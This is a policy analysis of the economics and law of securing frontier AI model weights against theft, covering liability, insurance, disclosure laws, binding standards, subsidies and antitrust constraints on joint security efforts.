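In an example from a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an AI system harms 100 people in a clinical trial, and each loses $100,000. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the victims, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

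Such a case might begin when criminals use a stolen model to shut down one hospital. The hospital's patients could collect damages for the much larger attacks that could have happened because the developer stored the model carelessly. Developers would then have a reason to prevent thefts even if they could never pay for the worst consequences.

There are several objections:

- The awards might be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and in this example they are 200 times as large.
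- Juries would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If they chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.
- A developer might concentrate on avoiding the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the catastrophe itself.

Theft poses a further difficulty because many near misses have no victims. If the contractors who got hold of a key to Mythos Preview had also come close to copying its weights, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to improve its security, but nobody outside the company would have had an injury to sue over.

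### What insurers could add

Liability insurance could turn a rare, enormous payment into a yearly bill that depends on the developer's security. If a policy covers $1 billion in damages and the chance of a full claim is 2% a year, the insurer needs about $20 million a year to break even. If better controls halve the risk, the insurer can charge $10 million less, which gives the developer a reason to adopt them. The insurer could also send inspectors, or refuse to cover a developer that keeps spare copies of its weights on poorly protected machines.

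Insurers have promoted safety in other industries. According to another LawAI commentary, fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build with brick, and property insurers later paid to develop safety standards for electrical equipment. Car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, which contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. They did so because lower risks let them offer cheaper policies and win customers.

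But those insurers had thousands of fires and crashes to learn from. With no confirmed thefts of frontier weights to study, an insurer can't easily tell whether the yearly chance of theft is 2% or 0.2%, or which controls reduce it. If the premium doesn't reflect the quality of a developer's security, insurance can weaken the incentive to protect the weights, because an insured developer has less to lose from a theft.

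Insurers also rely on policyholders not all making claims at once. A thief could use one stolen model to attack thousands of companies in the same month, and many of them might hold cyber policies with the same insurers. Thefts by states are also harder to insure because insurers commonly exclude war. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude at least state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Such a policy might still cover a quiet theft of weights but not an attack on the power grid with the stolen model.

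Insurance policies also have limits, so an insurer that covers $1 billion of a possible $5 trillion loss will reward a developer only for reducing the risk to that $1 billion. The developer has little reason to buy more cover, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. A government could make cover compulsory. If Baker's one-in-10,000 disaster were a yearly risk, the fair premium for full cover would be $500 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue in August 2026. Finding insurers that could pay a $5 trillion claim would be harder.

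AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising some of the money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of what they put in if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its safety practices. On a $1 billion bond, a one-percentage-point surcharge would cost a careless developer $10 million a year, even if no one sued it.

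The bonds would need a trusted way to score developers' safety, which for weights would have to include security measures that developers prefer to keep secret. Payment would also have to depend on a disaster that everyone could recognise, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, so a secret theft by an intelligence agency could not trigger it.

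## Would disclosure duties or binding security standards close the gap?

Lawsuits and insurance claims can't start until somebody notices a theft, but a government can act earlier by imposing a disclosure duty or a binding security standard. A disclosure duty requires developers to publish or report their security practices or incidents but lets them decide how well to protect the weights. A binding security standard requires them to reach a stated level of protection or apply stated controls.

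### Who would punish weak security?

Disclosure raises security spending only if someone who learns of weak security penalizes the developer for it. Customers could buy elsewhere, investors could sell their shares, and officials could withhold contracts or write stricter rules. How much pressure they apply depends on how much of the external loss they bear themselves.

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares demand for safe and secure AI in four markets. Businesses tend to be cautious, especially in regulated industries, and CNAS considers it a good sign that they are expected to be the most lucrative customers. But a bank mostly wants a reliable model and assurance that the bank's own documents are safe. If a spy agency copies the weights, the bank's service continues as before. Criminals might later use the stolen model to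 attack the bank, but they could do so whichever developer the bank had chosen, so it has little reason to pay more for a supplier that guards its weights well.

Consumers have even less reason to demand strong security for model weights. CNAS expects them to worry much less about risks to everyone's computers than about breaches that expose their personal information. Governments are the customers most likely to take catastrophic harm into account, and they can write security requirements into their contracts.

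The fourth market is a developer's own internal use, which has no customers to complain. CNAS warns that companies may protect internal models less because they don't plan to release them, even though the models could still leak. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 were unreleased, so no buyer could have penalized the companies for protecting them poorly.

Shareholders bear the developer's private loss, so disclosure can help them stop managers from neglecting the company's interests. Most shareholders bear little of the external loss. A pension fund that owns part of every large company is an exception, because it also holds shares in businesses that a stolen model might be used to attack. But at Anthropic the founders can outvote such a fund on most matters, so it could do little except sell.

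Buyers wouldn't have to care much about security for the developer to break even on it. In the earlier example, a $3 billion security package saved the developer $1.2 billion, so the developer would need another $1.8 billion in profit to cover the rest. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, better security would have to bring in $3.6 billion of sales, or about 5.5% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion.

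Customers would have to understand the disclosures to act on them. CNAS notes that model cards, which developers publish about new models, follow no common format and seem to be written for technical specialists. A business comparing two products can't easily use them to weigh the risks. Security is harder to describe publicly than most risks, because the details that would let a customer compare two developers would also help a thief decide which one to target. Disclosure to officials is probably more useful than disclosure to the public, because officials can read those details in confidence and represent the people who bear the external loss.

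### What a market for safety can and can't do

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models how far customers' demand can make an AI company invest in safety. One provider sells an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety work to do, then negotiates a price with each firm. The firms can do additional safety work themselves before they compete for customers. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies, and an accident occurs when a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice.

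In the basic model, only the firms lose money from accidents. The provider still has a reason to make its model safer, because the firms will pay more for it, but bargaining gives it only part of what they save. Let φ be the provider's bargaining power and ρ a measure of how well its safety work transfers to the firms' own tasks, both between 0 and 1. If the firms pay a flat subscription and do some safety work themselves, the provider's safety work comes to

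φ^(1/(1−ρ))

of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider does a quarter of that amount. The firms would all gain by paying it to do more, but separate negotiations don't bring that about.

This reasoning also applies to security when a breach would hurt customers, for example by exposing their documents. But it gives the provider almost no reason to guard weights, because customers lose little when weights are stolen. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare ignores harm to consumers from accidents. It also models only one provider, so it can't show what happens when developers race each other.

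The paper finds that requiring a minimum level of safety from the provider never lowers total safety, but may not raise it. As long as the firms still do some safety work of their own, they cut it by exactly as much as the provider adds, so the total rises only when the minimum is high enough that the firms stop altogether. Weights should be a simpler case, since customers do nothing to protect them and so have nothing to cut. A rule that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market. The paper also assumes perfect enforcement, and in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak safety rules could backfire, so the result gives a regulator only limited reassurance.

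### Making developers reveal thefts

A duty to disclose thefts targets the secrecy that lets a developer escape most of the cost. Suppose the developer in the $3 billion example would lose $2 billion from any theft and another $15 billion in business if the theft became public. If it would notice, and so have to disclose, one theft in five, its average loss from a theft rises from $2 billion to $5 billion. The security package cuts the chance of theft by 60 percentage points, so it would now save $3 billion on average, exactly what it costs. If the developer would notice more than one theft in five, it would buy the package.

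The same duty also makes it expensive for a developer to notice thefts. Without the package, the chance of theft is 80%, and monitoring that raised the share of thefts the developer notices from 20% to 30% would add $1.2 billion to its expected loss. The developer might therefore keep fewer logs or check them less carefully. Monitoring also lets a developer stop a theft halfway, which gives it some reason to monitor, but a government that requires reports should probably require a minimum of monitoring too.

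Reporting thefts to officials in confidence would avoid most of this problem, because the developer would lose little business by being honest. But it would also put less pressure on developers to spend on security. Officials could still warn other developers and inspect the one that was robbed.

### What a binding standard adds

A binding standard can impose the same delay on a developer's rivals. In the earlier race, a developer with an expected lead of six weeks refused a $20 million control that would have saved it $200 million, because the five-week delay would have cost it another $250 million. If both companies have to adopt the control, both are delayed and the lead stays roughly the same. The developer then spends $20 million to save $200 million, so it has no reason to object.

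Under a shared rule, the delay still has drawbacks for society, because everyone waits about five weeks longer for the next models and the developer's expected lead over anyone outside the rule shrinks. But the rule removes the $250 million from the decision, and that sum was mostly a transfer from one company to another.

A binding standard also helps when the public is only as safe as the least secure developer. In the example of two developers with equally dangerous models, the first $3 billion security package did the public little good while the second developer remained exposed. A rule requiring both to buy the package would cost $6 billion and save $14.4 billion, including $12 billion for the public. Neither developer would have to rely on the other's voluntary promise to buy it.

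Finally, under a binding standard, an inspector can find a missing control before anyone steals the weights. The fine for omitting it can be small enough for the company to pay, whereas damages after a catastrophe might exceed the company's assets. Where controls work only in combination, the standard can require all of them.

### Required outcomes or required controls?

A regulator could require an outcome, such as stopping the kinds of attackers SL3 is meant to stop, or specific controls, such as a second employee's approval before anyone can access the weights.

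If a standard requires an outcome, the developer can look for the cheapest way to achieve it. This is valuable because the developer knows its own systems best and the regulator doesn't know how a given control would affect research. But nobody can observe the outcome directly, and the specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about which attackers a given set of controls would stop.

Tests by hired attackers can fill part of this gap. Suppose such a team gets into a badly protected company 60% of the time and a well-protected one 10% of the time. An inspector who initially considers good and bad protection equally likely, and then sees three independent teams fail, can be 92% sure that the protection is good. The inspector would learn far less from three years without a reported theft. But the tests only measure protection against attackers like the testers. A team that costs $1 million can't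 show whether the company would withstand a billion-dollar operation with years of preparation.

Required controls are easier to check than required outcomes. An inspector can see, for example, whether a system requires a second approval. However, a developer can implement every control on the list and still keep a spare copy of the weights on a machine the list doesn't cover. Lists of controls also become outdated. CNAS thinks rigid rules are unlikely to work for a technology that changes this fast, and prefers a flexible set of policies that make companies bear more of the costs of weak security. Required outcomes also become outdated if the law defines attackers by team size, since AI systems can now do some of the team's work.

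A sensible rule would probably require a few cheap and clearly useful controls, such as monitoring access to the weights. Beyond those, it would specify which attackers developers must be able to stop and make developers pay for regular tests.

Either approach needs skilled officials. When the European Commission published its Code of Practice for AI developers in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. According to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had attracted leading specialists with higher pay and faster hiring.

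Foreign developers may escape the rule. If the rival in the race example is abroad and exempt, the control costs the domestic developer $270 million again. CNAS suggests making access to American computing infrastructure conditional on meeting basic security requirements. That might work on developers that need American chips, but it gives developers that can manage without them another reason to avoid them.

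### When does a required level beat a fine?

A government could charge developers for the risk they leave in place instead of requiring a level of protection. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If regulators knew every company's costs, they could get the same result either way. When they don't, requiring a set level may force companies to buy protection that costs too much, while a charge may leave the public with too little protection.

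Weitzman's answer depends on two slopes. Let c be how fast the cost of one more unit of protection rises as a company buys more, and b how fast the benefit of one more unit falls. Let σ² measure the regulator's uncertainty about the cost. Then the advantage of a charge over a required level is approximately

σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

The charge is better than the required level when c is larger than b, and worse when c is smaller. The company doesn't respond to uncertainty about the harm under either policy, so that uncertainty doesn't affect which policy is better unless it is related to the uncertainty about costs.

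For a single developer, this seems to favour a charge. If a theft would cost everyone else $20 billion, each percentage point of risk that the developer removes is worth $200 million to them, whether it is the first or the fiftieth, so b is zero. A fine of $20 billion after every theft would give the developer the right incentive even if the regulator didn't know what security costs.

The next table uses the package that cuts the chance of theft by 60 percentage points, which is worth $13.2 billion to everyone together. The developer knows what the package would cost, but the regulator no longer does. The cost is equally likely to be $3 billion or, because of lost research time, $15 billion.

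| Policy | Net benefit if the package costs $3 billion | Net benefit if it costs $15 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require the package | $10.2 billion | −$1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Fine of $20 billion after every theft | $10.2 billion | $0 | $5.1 billion |
| The same fine, but only one theft in ten comes to light | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the developer always has to pay the fine after a theft, the fine is better than the requirement by $900 million, because the developer buys the package only when it is worth its price. If only one theft in ten is discovered, the developer never buys the package. To restore the incentive, the government would have to raise the fine to $200 billion, which is more than even Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. In this example, the requirement is better whenever the developer would pay the fine after fewer than 15% of thefts.

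Instead of waiting for thefts, a government could charge each developer an annual fee based on its estimated risk of theft. But this would require the same inspections as a security standard, and the government would also have to convert the results into a probability of theft, which nobody knows how to estimate.

A required level also works better than a charge when protection has to pass a threshold. In the earlier example, a thief who stood to gain $100 million stopped trying only once the chance of success per attempt fell to 1%. Almost all the benefit comes from getting below that point, and a charge set slightly too low could leave the developer just above it. Weitzman's formula assumes smooth curves, so it doesn't strictly apply to such a jump, but the reasoning is similar. A required level is probably the better choice against states, because their thefts are the hardest to detect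 and their decision to attack may depend on a threshold. A fine is more likely to work when the thieves are criminals, because their thefts come to light more often.

### What the law requires for weights

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, mainly imposes disclosure duties (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, and a company may redact whatever it must to protect its own security.

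SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published framework, though the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Making these promises binding gives companies a reason to promise little, since a developer breaks the law if it promises SL4 and falls short, but not if it promises only SL2 and delivers it.

The duty to report incidents does not cover most thefts. A developer must report stolen weights to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A spy agency that copies a model and uses it quietly would probably never trigger the duty, even if the developer detected the copying as it happened. The office does receive regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, so at least some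 officials learn about models that no customer has seen.

New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to describe in detail how they secure unreleased weights and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Under the bill text, a theft of weights again counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt. A new state office will be able to consider further reporting requirements, which could perhaps cover other thefts.

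The European Union has a binding but vague standard. Article 55 of its AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, obliges developers of the most capable models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The security requirement sets an outcome without naming controls, but it doesn't define "adequate" by specifying which attackers developers must stop.

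The Code of Practice calls for protection against theft throughout a model's life and covers physical security and insiders as well as hackers, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Companies that sign it define their own tiers of risk and describe the security they would need at each tier. They also commit to keeping their framework at the state of the art. That could gradually improve security at the least secure companies, because a good defence at one company would put pressure on the others to match it. If no company goes beyond SL3, though, the state of the art may stay at that level.

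Signing the code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless calls the safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects and treats it as a minimum standard of practice.

### What it costs to break the rules

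Suppose a developer could save $500 million by skipping a security programme that the law requires. The table compares that saving with the maximum fine it could face.

| Law | Duty for weights | Maximum fine | Share of the $500 million saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | 0.2% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the company's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.2%, then 0.6% |
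| EU AI Act | Binding standard of "adequate" protection | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 390% if turnover is $65 billion |

California's fine is too small to be an effective deterrent on its own. Lawmakers cut the maximum fines in both California and New York. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's fell from $10 million and $30 million to their present amounts. Even the original fines would have been only 2% and 6% of the programme's cost. If these laws raise spending, it will mainly be because customers, investors or officials react to what companies publish, or because managers dislike being caught breaking the law.

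The European fine could change a large developer's decision. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine when a company breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, reports that the Commission's powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum is $1.95 billion for a developer with $65 billion in turnover in the preceding year. The Commission can also order the developer to fix the problem, so a developer that is caught may have to pay for the programme as well as the fine. Counting only these costs, the developer would do better to obey if it thought the chance of being caught and fined the maximum was above about 20%.

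A smaller developer might come to a different conclusion. If its turnover is $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is less than the programme costs. The maximum fine exceeds $500 million only when turnover is above about $16.7 billion. Scaling fines with turnover is fair in one sense, but a model stolen from a small company can do as much harm as one stolen from a large company, and a thief can choose to target the smaller one.

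The Commission has a stronger threat than fines. It can restrict a model's access to the European market, and its powers apply wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But a violation would be hard to prove. As in a negligence case, a developer at SL3 could point to competitors that do no more, and the Commission would have to explain why SL3 is too little for that model.

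### Approval before training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a new model until a regulator approves it. Delay can be expensive even without a fine. If the model would earn $200 million a month, withholding approval for two and a half months would cost the developer as much as the $500 million security programme. Two months of unnecessary checks would cost a developer $400 million even if it had done everything right.

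Approval at release comes too late to prevent theft during training and the months of testing that follow. *Certified Safe* (2024) therefore proposes requiring developers to get permission before training a very large model. The regulator would first verify the agreed security measures, then monitor training and decide what the developer must show before release. This would protect weights from the start, including those of models that never reach customers. *Certified Safe* lists companies' secret internal use of unapproved models as one difficulty. A threshold based on computing power might also catch models that pose little danger.

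The United States has moved towards requiring government approval for model releases without passing a licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 created an officially voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

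The withdrawal lasted 19 days, which would cost the developer of a model that earns $200 million a month about $125 million, or 125 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A developer that thinks officials will consider its security has a strong reason to improve it, but it doesn't know what level to aim for because nobody has published one. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A threat this unpredictable may lead developers to spend on good relations with officials instead of on protecting weights.

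In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require developers to have a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise". The programme would cover weights, training systems and internal processes, and would have to withstand both outsiders and insiders. Developers would describe it publicly in general terms and give an agency the details on request. They would also have to test their defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them.

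The proposal would fix the largest weakness in the state laws by requiring developers to report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, even if no one is harmed. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. An agency could read the detailed plans and test results that would be dangerous to publish, so it would know much more than customers do about which developers are falling behind on security.

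The security requirement is about as vague as the EU's. Anthropic's policy recommends roughly SL4 to the whole industry for models that can automate AI research, but the June proposals would not make that level compulsory. They list fines for skipping required evaluations, failing to publish a framework or failing to report incidents, but not for poor security. The options for blocking a model also depend mainly on missing reports, inadequate outside evaluations or a finding that the model is too dangerous as deployed. A developer with weak security could therefore keep releasing models if it met the reporting and evaluation requirements, unless assessors counted the possibility of theft as part of the risk.

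## Should governments pay for protection or help developers act together?

Governments can contribute money, secret information, or their own sites and staff to security. They can also help developers work together. Which is better depends on whether the developers would gain enough as a group to pay for the protection themselves.

### Protection that everyone can use

A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for anyone else, so each user would rather let others pay for it. *An Overview of the Economics of Cybersecurity and Cybersecurity Policy* (Cordes, 2011) gives the example of information about past attacks, software flaws and possible defences. A published method for guarding weights is similar, because a second developer can adopt it without taking it away from the first.

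In *Optimal solution to cybercrimes*, Majuca (2014) models n identical firms that can invest in shared security as well as in their own. Each firm stops spending on shared security when another dollar would save it only a dollar, even though that dollar would save the n firms n dollars in total. Free riding therefore has the same effect on shared spending as an externality ratio of n − 1. The firm in the standard example spends $60,000 on its own security. If five such firms could all use the same research, they would do best to spend about $257,800 on it in total, but no single firm would gain by raising the total above $60,000.

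Firms can solve this problem by forming a cooperative. Majuca finds that a cooperative invests the best amount for society if its members bear all the losses. AI developers bear only some of them. Suppose a $300 million research project would reduce the expected losses of five developers by $100 million each. Together they would save $500 million, so a government would only need to help them cooperate. If the project instead saved each developer $50 million and everyone else $1 billion, the developers would save only $250 million together, and even a perfectly run cooperative would turn it down. In that case the government should pay.

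Intelligence about foreign hackers is another public good, and often only governments have it. Suppose five developers know that a state is about to attack one of them, but not which one. Going offline for a month would cost a developer $50 million and save the target $200 million in expected losses. Without knowing the target, each developer expects going offline to save it only $40 million, so they all stay online. If an agency identifies the target, that developer will go offline. The warning wouldn't help much if the theft would cost the developer little, as with a secret theft by a spy agency.

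A bank buys its own vault, but taxpayers normally fund defence against foreign states. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

In the earlier example from Ebel and Mitra's model, deterring a thief who stood to gain $100 million cost $74.4 million. If the threat of sanctions or retaliation raised the thief's cost per attempt from $1 million to $10 million, deterrence would cost only $6.9 million. A developer that stood to lose $10 million would then pay for it without a subsidy. But a thief who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to fear retaliation.

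### What governments could provide

Gekker et al. and Brundage suggest most of the measures in the table, but few of these exist yet in the form they propose.

| Measure | Situation in 2026 | Cause of underinvestment it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research | A non-profit task force has drafted an SL5 standard, but some of the necessary hardware is missing | Free riding on methods that everyone can reuse |
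| Grants and tax credits | Mostly proposals | External losses and high fixed costs |
| Classified briefings | The NSA has an AI Security Center, which could share more about spies' methods | Developers' ignorance of who is attacking them |
| Government penetration tests | American and British institutes test what models can do; attacks by agencies on developers' own defences are mostly a proposal | Uncertainty about how well the defences work |
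| Secure data centres | US national laboratories work with developers, so far mainly on science; no SL5 site for frontier models | Fixed costs, and defences that work only when complete |
| Government purchasing | Proposals to tie contracts to verified security levels | Customers' lack of interest in weight security |

Research is the easiest of these to justify, because one project can help every developer. Brundage wants public money for confidential computing that works with full-size models, and tax credits for chip companies that deliver it sooner. He also wants free software that shows companies how to give staff access to a model without exposing the weights. Developers would have to adapt this software because their systems differ, but they wouldn't have to write their own from scratch.

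Briefings cost less than research, but agencies have to protect their sources, and many of the developers' employees have no security clearance. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, suggests copying a programme in which the Energy Department helps electricity companies with cyber risks. It also calls for a centre through which AI companies could share warnings.

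Government testers could test a developer's defences with the tools of a real intelligence agency, which private testers don't have. They could also tell buyers whether the developer had passed, without publishing details that would help a thief. This could help buyers because, as Cordes notes, cheap and ineffective products may drive out better ones when customers can't tell good security from bad.

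Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would require government help. The Energy Department's sites would be a sensible place to start providing that help, because the department already guards nuclear materials and secret weapons data. Sharing a site would spare each developer the cost of building its own, but a spy who got in might be able to steal several companies' models.

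Government contracts can make up for weak demand from other customers. A developer needed $3.6 billion in extra sales for the $3 billion package to pay off, so a government would have to offer $10.8 billion in new contracts to persuade three developers to buy it. Grants that covered each developer's $1.8 billion shortfall would cost only $5.4 billion in total, but contracts would also provide the government with AI services.

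A contract would have to cover every copy of the weights. Otherwise, a developer could keep the government's copy in a guarded building while serving the same model to other customers from ordinary machines, and a thief would take the weights from those machines.

### Paying for lost time

Subsidies usually cover the direct cost of security, but a developer in a close race may care more about the delay that security causes. In the earlier race example, the control saved the developer with a six-week lead $200 million, but the delay cost it $250 million. If the government paid the control's full direct cost of $20 million, the developer would still be $50 million worse off. It would need a total subsidy of $70 million to break even.

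A government would have to pay much more for a control that mainly stops spies. If the control saved the developer only $5 million, the government would have to pay it $265 million to adopt the control if its rival did not. If the rival adopted it too, the developer's lead would stay about the same and $15 million would be enough. A government could therefore offer money to each developer on the condition that all of them accept. A single developer that cared more about speed than about the grant could still block the plan by refusing, which is a reason to combine subsidies with a binding security standard.

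### Would public money replace private money?

If a government pays for security that a developer would have bought anyway, the public gets nothing for its money. When protection improves smoothly with spending, a government can bring about the best level for society by paying a share of each security dollar equal to

γ/(1 + γ),

with γ as the externality ratio. If γ is 10, the government pays 91%. The firm in the standard example then raises its security spending from $60,000 to about $430,700, but its own share is only about $39,200. So about $20,800 of the government's $391,500 replaces money the firm was already spending. The government could avoid this by subsidising only spending above $60,000, but it would need to know what the firm would have spent without help, and the firm would have reason to understate it.

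Public protection can crowd out private spending even when no money goes to the firm. In Majuca's model, better law enforcement usually leads firms to spend less on their own precautions. Suppose better counter-espionage lowers the starting chance of theft in the standard example from 64% to 36%. If the firm kept spending $60,000, its chance of theft would fall from 40% to 22.5%. But the firm now does best to spend only $20,000, which leaves the chance at 30%. The firm's cutback undoes about 43% of the improvement.

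Majuca concludes that a government should hold back some law enforcement so that firms protect themselves better. That would be a poor policy against spies. A developer that loses nothing from a secret theft won't spend money to prevent it, so law enforcement would have no private spending to crowd out.

The result also depends on Majuca's assumption that more policing makes a firm's own precautions less useful. Gordon and Loeb's second breach function can give the opposite result. Under that function, a firm that spends nothing on protection when the starting chance of theft is 95% would begin spending if public help lowered that chance to 64%. A government can also lead a developer to start spending by raising the thief's costs until the developer can afford deterrence.

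### Rich companies and government influence

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should help a company as rich as Anthropic. The objection is strongest against grants that pay for one company's buildings and guards. Research that every developer can use is easier to justify, and a government could charge rent for space in a secure data centre.

Subsidies can also lead developers to build models that aren't worth their full cost. Suppose a model would earn $2 billion but needs $3 billion of protection. Unless other people would gain at least $1 billion from the model, society is better off without it. The developer wouldn't train the model if it had to pay for the protection itself, but it would if a subsidy covered the full cost of protection.

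Government help also gives officials more power over developers. An agency that tests a developer's defences learns how to break in, and might want to keep a flaw secret to use against foreign systems. Vetting would give officials influence over whom a developer can employ. Full clearance investigations can cover a person's finances, foreign contacts, mental health treatment and social media. Gekker and colleagues suggest that developers could use selected parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without requiring formal clearances.

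A developer that depended on government buildings or contracts would find it harder to refuse the government's other demands. The Commerce Department already had enough power in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Gekker and colleagues want independent audits and clear limits on each side's authority, perhaps through a joint board of government and industry. These measures could help with ordinary disputes, but a board might have little influence over a determined president.

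### What antitrust law allows

Developers could avoid some of these problems by working together without public money, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and improve safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would make the subscriptions less valuable.

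*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Publicly praising a competitor's essay falls well short of promising to delay a particular model, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to worry about any joint safety project.

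Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

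Another expert doubted that courts could weigh safety against a loss of competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. Engineers had defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected that defence. Developers therefore have a stronger legal case if they can show that a joint project doesn't reduce competition.

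| Joint action | What the developers agree on | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about attackers | Nothing about their own products | Low |
| Paying for defensive research together | Tools that each may use or ignore | Fairly low |
| Adopting a common security level | Which attackers to stop and how to test the defences | Moderate; higher if the standard shuts out smaller rivals |
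| Delaying training or releases together | How fast to compete | High without government approval |

The risk ratings are rough, but sharing defences is clearly much safer than agreeing to slow down. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that Congress had not yet agreed on a long-term renewal, partly because of political objections to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

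In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists model theft and distillation among the threats that prompted it. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill, arguing that legal uncertainty can deter legitimate security work.

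When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they covered only public models. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from including unreleased ones. A similar limit on joint security work would be unfortunate, because stealing an unreleased model gives a thief the longest head start.

### Agreeing on a security level without agreeing to slow down

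A common security level is harder to classify, because strong controls can delay everyone's research. Developers could reduce the legal risk by letting an independent standards body choose the level and outside assessors check whether each company meets it. The assessors would report only whether a company had passed, so competitors wouldn't learn each other's plans. Unlike an agreement to slow down, where delay is the goal, this arrangement would let each company release models whenever it liked and keep any time it saved by finding a faster way to meet the standard.

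Even a standard like this could protect large companies from competition. A $500 million security programme would cost less than 1% of annual revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but 5% for one with $10 billion. Law360 reports that the Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). These criticisms apply much less to sharing a defensive tool that small developers can use for free.

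Under a voluntary standard, developers also can't be sure their rivals will adopt it. In the two-developer game, a promise to protect the weights if the other company does the same could solve this problem once each company bore enough of the external harm. But a conditional promise between competitors looks much more like an agreement than two separate decisions do. Developers could ask for a business review letter before making such a promise. They could instead ask the government to make the standard binding, and even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit accept that developers may make that request.
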